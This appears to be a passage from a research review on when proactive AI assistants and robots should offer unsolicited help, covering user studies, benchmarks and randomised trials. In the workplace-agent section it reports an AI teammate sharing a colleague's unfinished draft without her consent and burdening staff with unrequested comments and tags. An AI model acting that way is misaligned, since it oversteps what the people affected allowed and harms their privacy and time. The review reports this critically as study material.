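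By this formula, the tray robot's help with objects that people could reach was worth very little, because people were so much faster than the robot. Yet 13 of 18 participants ranked constant help first. The model can account for this, because help may also have social value, such as companionship, but Ramnauth and colleagues leave open how to measure it. The formula also needs care when only one of them can do the task at a time. If the robot does it, the person saves all the time they would have spent, so taking over looks most useful for the slowest person. If that person is slow because they are learning, the robot will still take over unless the formula includes a high enough cost.

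### Advice during a game, programming and writing

PEARL, an AI adviser for a puzzle game about parallel programming, by default sent a message each time a player added a new link to the board. In *Oops, Not Now* (Li, Maram and colleagues, 2026), ten players with computer science degrees spent 20 minutes on one level with PEARL and 20 on another with a tool that displayed other players' solutions. Average frustration was 56.5 out of 100 with PEARL and 43.2 with the other tool.

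Four of the ten players objected to the interruptions. One complained that advice arrived "even though you haven't finished your updates", and another that PEARL gave the answer before anyone asked for it. Two of these four also thought PEARL's explanations complemented the other tool, so they objected to the timing more than to the content.

The comparison does not show how much of the frustration came from unsolicited help. Three players found the messages generic or repetitive, and one read advice about an element that was no longer on the board. The other tool used pictures instead of conversation, and each player tried the two tools on levels of different difficulty.

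Programmers seem to have had a better experience. *Need Help?* (2024) reports a randomised experiment with chat assistants that made suggestions unasked. According to the paper, such assistants "can generally increase the number of tasks completed", and they improved people's experience of coding. The timing of suggestions and the assistant's level of involvement changed how people worked with it. The number of finished tasks is a suitable measure for programmers who mainly want working code, but not for PEARL's players, some of whom said that unsolicited help spoiled the fun.

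*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind project in which 16 employees of a large software company wrote essays, stories and work documents with AI helpers for a week. The writers could design each helper by giving it a role, such as finding evidence or challenging an argument, and deciding when it could step in. When a helper stepped in, a small tag appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds if the writer ignored it. Clicking the tag opened a suggestion phrased as a question, and the writer could also have the AI insert or revise text.

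The 66 sessions lasted 17 minutes on average, and the helpers made 1,100 suggestions, or about one a minute. The table shows what writers did with the suggestions.

| When the suggestion came | Number | Ignored | Opened only | Opened, then asked the AI to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a pause in typing | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| At the end of a sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| After the writer selected some text | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |

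Writers ignored most of the suggestions but still rated the help, on average, 8.11 out of 10 for helpfulness and 7.85 for timeliness. They said ignoring a tag took almost no effort. Pauses were the least successful trigger, probably because a writer who stops typing may be thinking. Selecting text was the most successful, but it is close to asking for help.

Zhang and colleagues did not compare the helpers with help on request or with no help, so the high scores do not show that unsolicited suggestions were better than either. All 16 writers already used AI for writing at least once a week, and people who avoid such tools might react differently.

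### Choosing how far an assistant may go

*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* tested SpotMe, a browser extension that followed people's screen activity, mouse and speech as they explored public data on deaths involving US police. About every 15 seconds, it decided whether to help, ask or stay silent. The 16 participants used it in a single session of about 90 minutes, then chose the setting they would want on their own computer:

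- Seven would let it help directly, though they still expected it to ask or stay silent at times.
- Four would let it ask first but not help directly.
- Two would keep it silent until they asked for something.
- Three said that it would depend on the situation.

People's feelings about interruptions did not fully explain these answers. One participant felt pressured and self-conscious when SpotMe responded before they had finished a thought, but still chose direct help because answering repeated offers would be "tedious and annoying". Two of the three undecided participants wanted direct help with unfamiliar material and offers of help once they knew it better, which fits the idea that skill matters. One of the two who chose silence wanted an exception if they completely misread the data.

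Thirteen of the 16 gave SpotMe at least 5 out of 7 for stepping in at appropriate moments. Choosing those moments seems to be difficult. In an earlier trial, a researcher secretly played the assistant for 14 other people and could see their screens and hear them think aloud, but only 38 of the 70 unsolicited messages got a positive response. The team was exploring different kinds of help rather than trying to get every message right, so a more careful person might have done better.

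SpotMe also recorded some of the moments when it had stayed silent, with its reasons. Before reading the record, some participants had thought the silence was a delay or that SpotMe was waiting for a question. All 16 said the record helped them understand its decisions, though some disagreed with those decisions. One person told it, "Don't stay silent next time." A helper that stays silent doesn't learn whether the person wanted help. Such feedback could partly solve this problem, but only for people willing to review the helper's decisions.

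### An AI teammate at work

Help becomes harder to manage when one assistant serves a whole team. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) examines Team Agent, an AI system developed at Google that joined the chats and shared documents of more than 20 teams at a large technology company. It could file bug reports, schedule meetings, summarise discussions and send private messages, whether or not anyone had asked it to. It produced more than 11,000 responses over five months.

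The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams. One called the agent a "lifesaver", and others had to manage or ignore it. People reacted differently to similar suggestions. One person was glad when it proposed turning a long exchange into a meeting. Another was annoyed when it did so during a lively debate that was going well. A third pointed out that such a proposal creates an obligation, because when neither colleague wants to meet, one of them has to turn the meeting down.

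The agent's unsolicited actions could also make work for other people. It treated differences between successive versions of documents as errors and left many comments about them, which took up part of a morning for a group of developers. It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. When a colleague asked someone how her poster was going, the agent shared a link to the unfinished draft with the team. The agent had access to the file, but she had not agreed to show it to anyone.

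Qadri and colleagues report that whether people accepted the agent's initiative depended on how they thought it would affect their own control. Interviewees also felt that an agent should gradually earn its freedom to act. Although the deployment lasted five months, eight of the 17 interviewees had used the agent for a month or less, including four who had used it for a week. The researchers deliberately recruited people with positive and negative views, so the interviews identify possible problems but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

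### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement is only about words. Newman, Aronson and colleagues (2022), in *Helping People Through Space and Time*, a review of more than 200 papers on assistive robots, call help "reactive" when it follows an explicit command. Baraglia and colleagues use the same word for help that starts when the robot detects a delay. Someone who reads that people in Baraglia and colleagues' experiment disliked the "reactive" robot could conclude that they disliked having to ask, when the experiment found the opposite.

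The studies also differ in how long people used the helper and what they judged.

| Study | People | Experience with the helper | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baraglia and colleagues | 18 | One session of about 45 minutes | Three versions of a robot they had used |
| San Martin and colleagues | 20 | None with a robot that gave advice | An imagined robot |
| Li and colleagues | 10 | 20 minutes | An adviser they had used |
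| Zhang and colleagues | 16 | At least four writing sessions in a week | Helpers they had set up themselves |
| *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* | 16 | One session of about 90 minutes | An assistant they had used, and settings for imagined future use |
| Qadri and colleagues | 17 | One week to five months | An agent in their own workplace |

How people react to help seems to depend more on whether it takes over the part they want to do themselves than on whether the task is joint or personal. The writing helpers asked questions and left the text to the writer unless given further instructions, while PEARL sometimes gave away the answer to a puzzle. A preference for help with joint tasks over personal ones could explain the reactions to the tray and the puzzle game, but not why people liked help with writing, which is personal, or objected to Team Agent in team chat, which is shared.

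Physical help may also be easier to accept than words. A person can keep working while a robot moves a cup, but has to stop to read a message. In the tray study, people often recorded their last step on a tablet while the robot worked. This explains some of the difference between the tray robot and PEARL, but not the success of the writing helpers, whose tags could be read at a glance. It also doesn't explain the trouble with Team Agent, which often came from what it did rather than what it wrote. None of these studies compared physical and spoken help with the same task.

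How often a helper steps in explains little by itself about how people react. The writing helpers stepped in about once a minute and the tray robot whenever it could, and people liked both. The mathematics tutor usually waited and caused little disruption, but that may also be because its messages responded to clear errors. The effect of frequent help depends on how much attention each intervention demands. For example, a dozen fading tags may disturb someone less than one meeting proposal that they have to decline.

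The evidence for waiting until the end of a step is better. PEARL's messages arrived while players were still changing the board. In the tray study, participants had to stop and record each step, which gave the robot a natural break to act in. Writers opened 44% of the suggestions that came at the end of a sentence and 36% of those that came after a pause. But the writers had chosen the triggers for each helper, so the suggestions may have differed in kind as well as timing. For example, one helper that made language more businesslike made suggestions only at the end of a sentence, and a change of wording is easy to hand over to an AI.

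Pipeline Mag's *Google's AI Teammate Study Warns Against What Ando Just Launched* (2026) describes a five-day study of a code editor that supports the same conclusion. Programmers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came just after they had committed changes, and dismissed 62% of those that interrupted them mid-task. The article is AI-written and second-hand, so these figures deserve less weight than the writing study's.

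Control over settings is another plausible explanation, but being able to turn help off is not enough. Players could turn off PEARL's unsolicited messages, yet four still objected to them. The messages were on by default, so players were interrupted before they had any reason to look for the setting. The writers, by contrast, decided before they began what each helper was for and when it could step in. Team Agent let individuals limit private messages and hide documents, but one person's settings could not stop it from interrupting a conversation others had invited it to join.

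Some systems adjust themselves instead. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* describes Codellaborator, a programming assistant that changes how often it steps in based on which suggestions the user ignores. Users don't have to adjust a setting, but they may ignore a useful suggestion because they are busy. One SpotMe user objected when a negative comment they had meant to apply only once seemed to affect a later decision.

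Control also cannot explain why people liked the tray robot's constant help, since they had no say over its timing. They may not have needed any, because the robot had an exact picture of the finished tray and so would rarely do something they didn't want. Team Agent, by contrast, had to infer whether colleagues were quarrelling or just exchanging ideas, and whether a file was ready to share. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the tray robot the wrong picture of the finished tray in some rounds and seeing whether people still ranked constant help first.

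## What unwanted help costs and how the cost is measured

People who have used a helper can usually say whether they liked it, but their liking doesn't reveal how much an unwanted intervention cost them. Any calculation of when to step in needs that figure. Suppose the woman with the shelf is about to work out which way the holes face when her friend leans over and turns the panel round. She could lose several things:

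- Attention: she was picturing how the frame fits together and has to start again once he has finished.
- Time: she has to tell him that she is fine, or take out the screw he has just put in.
- Her view of herself: she may conclude that he thinks she can't build a shelf. This is self-threat, a person's sense that an event calls their competence or independence into question.
- Willingness to accept help later: the next time he speaks up, she may wave him away even though the frame is about to fall.

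She also loses the chance to learn from the task. A stopwatch can measure the lost time and some of the lost attention. Self-threat has no natural unit, and a loss of willingness may not show until weeks later. These harms don't rise and fall together. A two-second remark can hurt all evening, while a robot that blocks the table for a minute may not hurt anyone's pride.

### Why help can hurt the person who receives it

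Jeffrey Fisher, Arie Nadler and Sheryle Whitcher-Alagna proposed an influential explanation in *Recipient Reactions to Aid* (1982), a review of earlier research. Help can convey that the helper cares, but also that the recipient is inferior or dependent. If the caring message is stronger, people tend to feel better, think well of the helper and accept the help. If the threatening message is stronger, they tend to feel worse, think less of the helper and try harder to manage alone. That effort can be useful, because someone who dislikes needing help may learn to do without it.

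This model explains why the same act can please one person and offend another, but it predicts a reaction only if researchers can tell beforehand which message will be stronger. They can judge this partly by how much the task matters to the person's self-image. A professional carpenter might mind advice about building a shelf far more than a beginner would.

Another guide is whether the helper had reason to think help was needed. In *Social Stigma and the Potential Costs of Assumptive Help* (1996), Monica Schneider and colleagues studied "assumptive help", which is unsolicited help given without evidence that this particular person needs it. Black students who received such help from a white student rated their own competence lower than those who received none. The help could suggest that the white student had presumed they were less able. The friend on the sofa has at least watched the woman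 turn the panel over for a minute. If he had taken the screwdriver from her before she opened the box, he could only have been acting on a belief about people like her.

If the threat comes from what help implies, help that goes unnoticed should avoid it. Niall Bolger and colleagues found some evidence for this in *Invisible Support and Adjustment to Stress* (2000). They asked couples to keep daily diaries while one partner prepared for the New York bar examination. The examinees' mood was better when their partners reported giving support that the examinees had not noticed, and tended to be worse when they noticed the support. The diaries can't establish that noticing the support worsened their mood, since people may receive more obvious support, or notice it more, when they are already struggling.

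The friend could move the screws within the woman's reach while she is looking at the instructions. This would save her some time without suggesting that he doubted her. But she can't refuse help that she doesn't know about. If she wanted to build the shelf alone, larger acts of hidden help would leave her with a false belief about what she had achieved.

### Self-threat from an AI assistant

Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested whether unsolicited help from AI also causes self-threat. They asked full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. In the first experiment, 761 people each read one of four versions of the story. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor, and the reader either asked for help and the helper agreed, or saw a pop-up message that began "Hey, let me help you with this."

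In the second experiment, 571 people read about an AI add-on for PowerPoint. They either asked it for help, received an offer that ended "Would you like me to proceed?", or learned that it had already used their data to draft the presentation.

Participants then rated five statements about self-threat from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four were that the helper made them question their competence, challenged their status, made them anxious and challenged their ability. The fifth was that they would probably lose status by using its ideas. They rated four statements about accepting the help and four about the technology's usefulness on the same scale. They also rated how likely they would be to recommend that their company keep using the technology, where 0 meant they would not.

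| Version of the story | Self-threat | Willingness to accept help | Usefulness | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | | | |
| Colleague, requested | 1.83 | 6.24 | 5.79 | 80.5 |
| Colleague, unsolicited | 2.83 | 5.46 | 5.44 | 72.5 |
| ChatGPT, requested | 2.37 | 5.43 | 5.31 | 66.1 |
| ChatGPT, unsolicited | 2.70 | 4.91 | 5.08 | 57.2 |
| *Second experiment* | | | | |
| AI add-on, requested | 2.47 | 5.38 | 5.52 | 58.7 |
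| AI add-on, offered | 2.93 | 4.88 | 5.27 | 51.5 |
| AI add-on, already given | 2.84 | 5.08 | 5.38 | 55.6 |

Unsolicited help was more threatening than requested help in every comparison, but the size of the effect varied. Harari and Amir report it as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's self-threat ratings associated with the type of help. It was 0.069 for the colleague and 0.008 for ChatGPT, so whether people requested ChatGPT's help accounted for less than 1% of the variation. In the second experiment, the three types of help together accounted for about 2%.

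All seven averages are also well below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants on average disagreed that the helper threatened them. They disagreed slightly less when they hadn't asked for help. A minority may still have felt strongly threatened, because the ratings varied widely (a standard deviation of 1.50 for unsolicited help from ChatGPT).

Participants found requested help more threatening from ChatGPT than from the colleague (2.37 against 1.83), but they found unsolicited help about equally threatening from either. Harari and Amir suggest that people accept help from colleagues more easily because they are used to exchanging favours with them, and that this doesn't carry over to AI. This explanation is a conjecture, because they did not measure whether participants were thinking about favours.

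They also argue that self-threat is one reason people turn down unsolicited help. In the first experiment, each extra point of self-threat was associated with 0.42 points less willingness to accept help. Unsolicited help from ChatGPT raised self-threat by 0.33 points, which by this estimate would lower willingness by about 0.14. Willingness actually fell by 0.52, so self-threat would explain only about a quarter of the drop. Losing control of the task could explain some of the rest. Even the estimate of a quarter is uncertain, because participants rated self-threat and willingness in the same questionnaire, and someone who found the message irritating might have rated the helper poorly on every question.

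Harari and Amir found no significant difference in threat between an offer of help and help already given, though many designers would expect an offer to be less threatening because the person can say no. The margin of error is wide enough that an offer could be about 0.2 points less threatening or almost 0.4 points more. The experiment doesn't support the idea that a confirmation button removes the threat, but it also doesn't prove that offers and finished drafts are equally threatening.

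The stories also differed both in who took the initiative and in whether they implied that the participant wanted help. Participants who read that they had asked for help could assume they wanted it, while those who received an unexpected message had read only that they were working, with no sign that they were stuck. The unexpected message therefore resembles assumptive help, and people might react differently to a helper that had watched them fail twice.

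Harari and Amir acknowledge that imagining a message differs from receiving one during real work. Someone who only imagines the message loses no train of thought and gets no useful draft. They also chose a presentation as the task because other people judge it, and this may have made help more threatening than it would be with a private or routine task. They measured intentions at one moment, so nobody knows whether the threat would fade with daily use or lead people to switch the assistant off.

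### What different measures capture

Researchers have several ways to measure the cost of help, and each misses something important.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Self-threat, annoyance, sense of control | Costs people don't notice, and how they would act |
| Time to resume the task | Some of the lost attention | Hurt feelings, and poorer work after a quick restart |
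| Acceptance and dismissal rates | Immediate reactions to help that was given | Whether accepted help did any good, and moments of silence |
| Prices or budgets | What people give up to get help | Costs that the researchers did not price |
| Benchmarks that score silence | Unnecessary or badly timed interventions | Effects on a live user |

Questionnaires are the only direct way to learn about self-threat, but the answers depend on what the researchers ask. *Jarvis* (2026) describes an AI agent that takes part in spoken group conversations. Participants first used a version that spoke without asking, then one that raised a hand and waited for permission. Their average rating rose from 3.57 to 4.70 for "not intrusive" and from 3.83 to 4.57 for "did not interrupt others", where higher is better. They rated the agent's timing about the same in both versions. Everyone used the hand-raising version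 second, so the ratings may have risen only because participants had got used to the agent.

The improvement, if real, is compatible with Harari and Amir's result, because raising a hand protects people's attention by letting them finish their sentence but still suggests that they have missed something. A designer who asked only about intrusiveness could conclude that offers solve the problem, and one who asked only about self-threat could conclude that offers are useless.

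*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) puts a price on both time and help. Sixty-six people played Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a grid to free a red one. They started each puzzle with $3 and lost one cent for every second they took and five cents for every move the AI made. They kept their average remaining budget as a bonus. A third had no AI, and another third could press a button for help. The rest set a timer before each puzzle, for example to have the AI make five moves whenever they had been idle for ten seconds.

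Five AI moves cost 25 cents, plus up to five cents for the time the AI took to make them. The help therefore paid for itself only if the player would have needed about 30 seconds or more to get equally far alone.

All three groups made similar progress on the puzzles. The group without AI kept more of its money than the timer group, by a margin that was just statistically significant. It also kept more than the button group, but that difference could have been due to chance. The timer group nevertheless rated the AI higher than the button group did, at 5.0 out of 7 against 4.1 for helpfulness and 4.8 against 3.8 for the quality of its help. These two differences were significant only after adjusting for how much help people had used or how far they had got. People can evidently enjoy help that leaves them slightly worse off, at least by the measure that determined their bonus.

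Luo and colleagues also recorded how long players paused after the AI finished, a measure close to the time needed to resume a task. The pause averaged 4.4 seconds after help triggered by the button and 5.3 seconds after help triggered by the timer, but the difference was not significant. The pause is hard to interpret because a player might be recovering from the interruption or planning the next few moves from a better position.

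The study is less informative about unwanted help, because the timer group had chosen when the AI would step in and could stop it at any point. The researchers also set the price of help. They could instead measure the cost of an interruption by letting people pay to silence a helper, or by offering them money to leave it on. If someone refused 20 cents to be interrupted once but accepted 50, the interruption would cost them somewhere between 20 and 50 cents.

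### How a high acceptance rate can hide a loss

Acceptance rates are popular because software can record them without asking users any questions. But they don't show what would have happened without the suggestions. If a user accepts 80 of the 100 suggestions a writing assistant makes in a day, for example, the user might have made some of those 80 changes anyway.

| What happens | Number | Seconds gained or lost each time | Total |
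|---|---|---|---|
| The user accepts, and it saves real work | 20 | +60 | +1,200 |
| The user accepts, but was about to write the same thing | 50 | +2 | +100 |
| The user accepts, then finds a mistake and undoes it | 10 | −60 | −600 |
| The user dismisses it | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| The user reads any suggestion and gets back to work | 100 | −10 | −1,000 |

The user accepts 80% of the suggestions but loses five minutes overall. Most of the accepted suggestions are nearly worthless because the user would have written the same words two seconds later. The loss would disappear if reading a suggestion and getting back to work took seven seconds instead of ten. The acceptance log doesn't record that time, so it can't show on its own whether the suggestions help.

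Suppose the developers make the assistant more selective, and it now makes 30 suggestions. Fifteen save real work, five duplicate what the user was about to write, two contain mistakes and the user dismisses eight. The acceptance rate falls to 73%, so a company that judged the assistant by that rate would restore the old version, even though the user now gains 900 + 10 − 120 − 300 = 490 seconds, or about eight minutes.

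For this reason, Tang and colleagues argue that acceptance rates alone cannot show how valuable a helper is in use, and that evaluators should compare each intervention with silence. The example also leaves out self-threat. If the suggestions made the user feel like a poor writer, the old version would be even worse, but that feeling cannot be converted into seconds.

### Benchmarks that score silence

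Like MindHelper, other benchmarks check whether a system stays silent when it should, but how heavily they penalise unnecessary interventions depends on the scoring. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared systems that watch video and speak up when something needs attention. It used F1, a common score that combines the share of the right moments a system catches with the share of its responses that are correct. When the systems were given only a general role, the paper's own system scored 1.47 points higher than LiveStar. But LiveStar made 7.65 unnecessary responses a minute, or about one every eight seconds, while the paper's system made 0.18, or about one every five and a half minutes. People using the two systems would notice a much bigger difference than the F1 scores suggest.

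*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) presents PITCH, a benchmark that tests timing in group chats. Small groups, 89 people in all, held 35 typed conversations about research or about planning a trip or event. They then wrote factual messages that could have helped, such as the price of a bus fare. Each group member marked the ideal point for each message and the range of acceptable points, or said that it should not appear.

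The researchers gave AI models these messages and revealed the conversations one turn at a time. At each turn, a model had to decide whether to post the message, and it could not reverse the decision later. For comparison, 56 people who had not taken part in the conversations did the same task.

| | At someone's ideal point | Within someone's acceptable range | Too early for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
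| AI models, average of 28 configurations | 19.0% | 50.5% | 46.4% |
| People outside the conversation | 23.7% | 53.7% | 39.7% |
| A turn chosen at random | 3.7% | 25.5% | not reported |

People did slightly better than the average model but worse than the best configuration, which used Gemini 3.6 Flash and chose an ideal point 32.8% of the time. The task is hard for anyone who can't see what comes next. When models could read the whole conversation first, they chose an acceptable point 92.7% of the time.

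The models' written reasoning suggests why they posted messages too soon. They justified posting a message by its relevance to the current turn in 92.8% of cases, and explicitly considered waiting in only 0.14%. A message can be relevant at many points in a conversation, so relevance is a poor reason to post it at the first opportunity.

PITCH provides much better evidence about when to speak than about whether to. Participants had written the messages to be useful, and only 44 of their 1,091 judgements were that a message should not appear. Wang and colleagues also point out that participants judged each message with hindsight, and that the messages had never actually interrupted the conversations. In a live chat, an early message might have changed the subject. And because each judgement concerned a single message, the benchmark can't measure the annoyance of receiving many.

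Another way to score silence is to study when human instructors speak. In *FLUID*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used recordings of people doing practical tasks while an instructor watched through their camera. They called an intervention necessary if the person would otherwise have made a mistake, got stuck or lacked information, and optional if the person would have carried on correctly anyway. When people worked at their own pace from a recipe, a necessary intervention followed 12.9% of completed steps and an optional one followed 17.5%. The instructor said nothing after the other 69.6%. In sessions led more by the instructor, where people relied on being told each step, a necessary intervention followed 65.9% of completed steps.

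The benchmark doesn't penalise a system for staying silent when an intervention was optional, which is fairer than requiring it to copy every "nice" and "uh-huh". But if the system speaks when the instructor did not, this counts as a mistake, even though the person might have been glad of the advice.

### What a silent helper never learns

The instructors' silences are hard to score because nobody recorded what would have happened if they had spoken. Wang and colleagues make the same point about chats, where you can't tell from a transcript when people would have welcomed information nobody gave them. Statisticians call this a selection problem, because the data come only from moments when someone chose to intervene, and those moments may differ from the rest.

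A helper that learns from its own experience creates this problem for itself. Suppose an assistant offers help whenever it puts the chance that the user wants it above 0.56, and it has two wrong beliefs:

- It thinks people who sigh want help 70% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. It makes offers, users refuse most of them, and it soon lowers its estimate.
- It thinks people who reread the instructions want help 40% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. It makes no offers, so nothing ever corrects its estimate.

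Over time the assistant may become too quiet, while its acceptance rate looks better and better.

It could correct its estimate of 40% by sometimes making an offer when it would normally stay silent. If it did so in 5% of cases, it would make 100 offers over 2,000 moments when someone was rereading the instructions. Users would accept about 70 of them, which is enough to show that the estimate is far too low. The other 30 or so offers would be unwanted.

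Acceptance still wouldn't show whether the help left people better off. To find out, the assistant would also have to randomly withhold help in some cases where it would normally give it, then compare the results. This is reasonable only if either choice would be defensible. For example, the friend could toss a coin to decide whether to mention the holes, but not whether to catch the falling frame.

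### Deciding by chance whether to prompt

Health researchers already use chance in this way. In a micro-randomised trial, chance determines whether an app sends a person a prompt, and this is repeated many times for each person. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a current trial of Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth well. Participants' electric toothbrushes record when they brush. Twice a day, for up to 135 days, there is a 0.5 probability that the app sends a prompt.

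In an invented example, one participant has 200 of these decisions and brushes for an average of 95 seconds when the app sends a prompt and 85 seconds when it doesn't. Chance determined whether the app sent each prompt, so the occasions with and without one should be alike in every other respect, such as how tired the person was. The estimated effect of a prompt is therefore 95 − 85 = 10 seconds.

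If the app sends prompts only on evenings when it expects poor brushing, the prompts can look harmful even when they help. Suppose the person brushes for 70 seconds on those evenings and 100 seconds on the others. The prompts may still be adding ten seconds, if the person would have brushed for only 60 without them.

The probability can differ from 0.5, as long as the researchers know what it was. In the first Oralytics trial, which ran from 2023 to 2024, a learning algorithm set it. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the algorithm estimated how much a prompt would improve the outcome, and the probability depended on that estimate. Analysts can correct for unequal probabilities by giving more weight to rarer events. For example, a prompt that had a 25% chance of being sent counts four times.

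Timing also influences the effect measured in such a trial. In the first trial, the app timed its prompts by when people had said they usually brushed. In 47.6% of the half-days with both a prompt and some brushing, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. If a timely prompt adds 20 seconds of brushing and a late one adds nothing, the average effect in those half-days is about ten seconds. A disappointing average could therefore come from prompts that would have helped if they had arrived earlier.

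The current trial updates its schedule of prompts from each person's recent habits. Among the first 20 people to finish, the planned time fell within the three hours before brushing in 58.8% of cases, compared with 48.8% for the times people had given. These results from Gullapalli and colleagues are preliminary and so far cover only timing, not whether the prompts improve brushing.

Comparing one half-day with the next also misses the slower harms of prompting. Someone who has learned from dozens of messages to ignore the app will ignore it whether or not the next coin toss sends a prompt. For Oralytics, *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) subtracts a term from the algorithm's reward to represent the delayed harm of sending messages. Researchers can also estimate this harm from the trial itself, because chance sometimes produces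 several prompts in a row. If a prompt adds less after a week with many prompts than after a week with few, people are probably becoming tired of them. Steyvers and Mayer had to assume how fast this happens when they simulated an adviser, but a trial of this kind could measure it.

### Why everyday help is harder to test

The toothbrushing researchers can do all this because they agree on what to improve. The registration of the first trial, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, names a brushing score as the main outcome, which a toothbrush can record twice a day. In *When Should the Agent Speak?*, a survey of always-on assistants, An argues that everyday help has no comparable outcome. A developer could randomise an assistant's interventions but wouldn't know which outcome they should improve.

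The friend could judge his help by how soon the woman finishes the shelf, how sturdy it is, how much she learns or how proud she feels. If he told her about the holes on a randomly chosen half of her panels, she might finish those panels sooner but enjoy working on them less. The experiment would measure both effects accurately, but it wouldn't show whether he should have told her.

Developers may be tempted to measure whatever is easiest to record. *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* describes a trial with 350 users of Drink Less, an app for people who want to drink less alcohol. Each evening at eight, the researchers randomised whether each user got a notification, then measured whether the user opened the app within the next hour. This is a sensible test of whether notifications bring people back to the app, but it doesn't measure whether they drank less or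 resented the reminder. An assistant that learned to maximise a similar measure could become very good at getting people's attention, even when taking up their attention is part of the harm of unwanted help.

Asking people afterwards whether they were glad of the help would let each person apply their own standard. The woman could say that she minded the hint about the holes but was grateful when he held the frame. Her answer would still depend on how things turned out, and she can't know how she would have managed without him. Researchers could also ask people after random silences whether they would have liked some help just then, and compare the answers. They would have to ask sparingly, since each question is another interruption.
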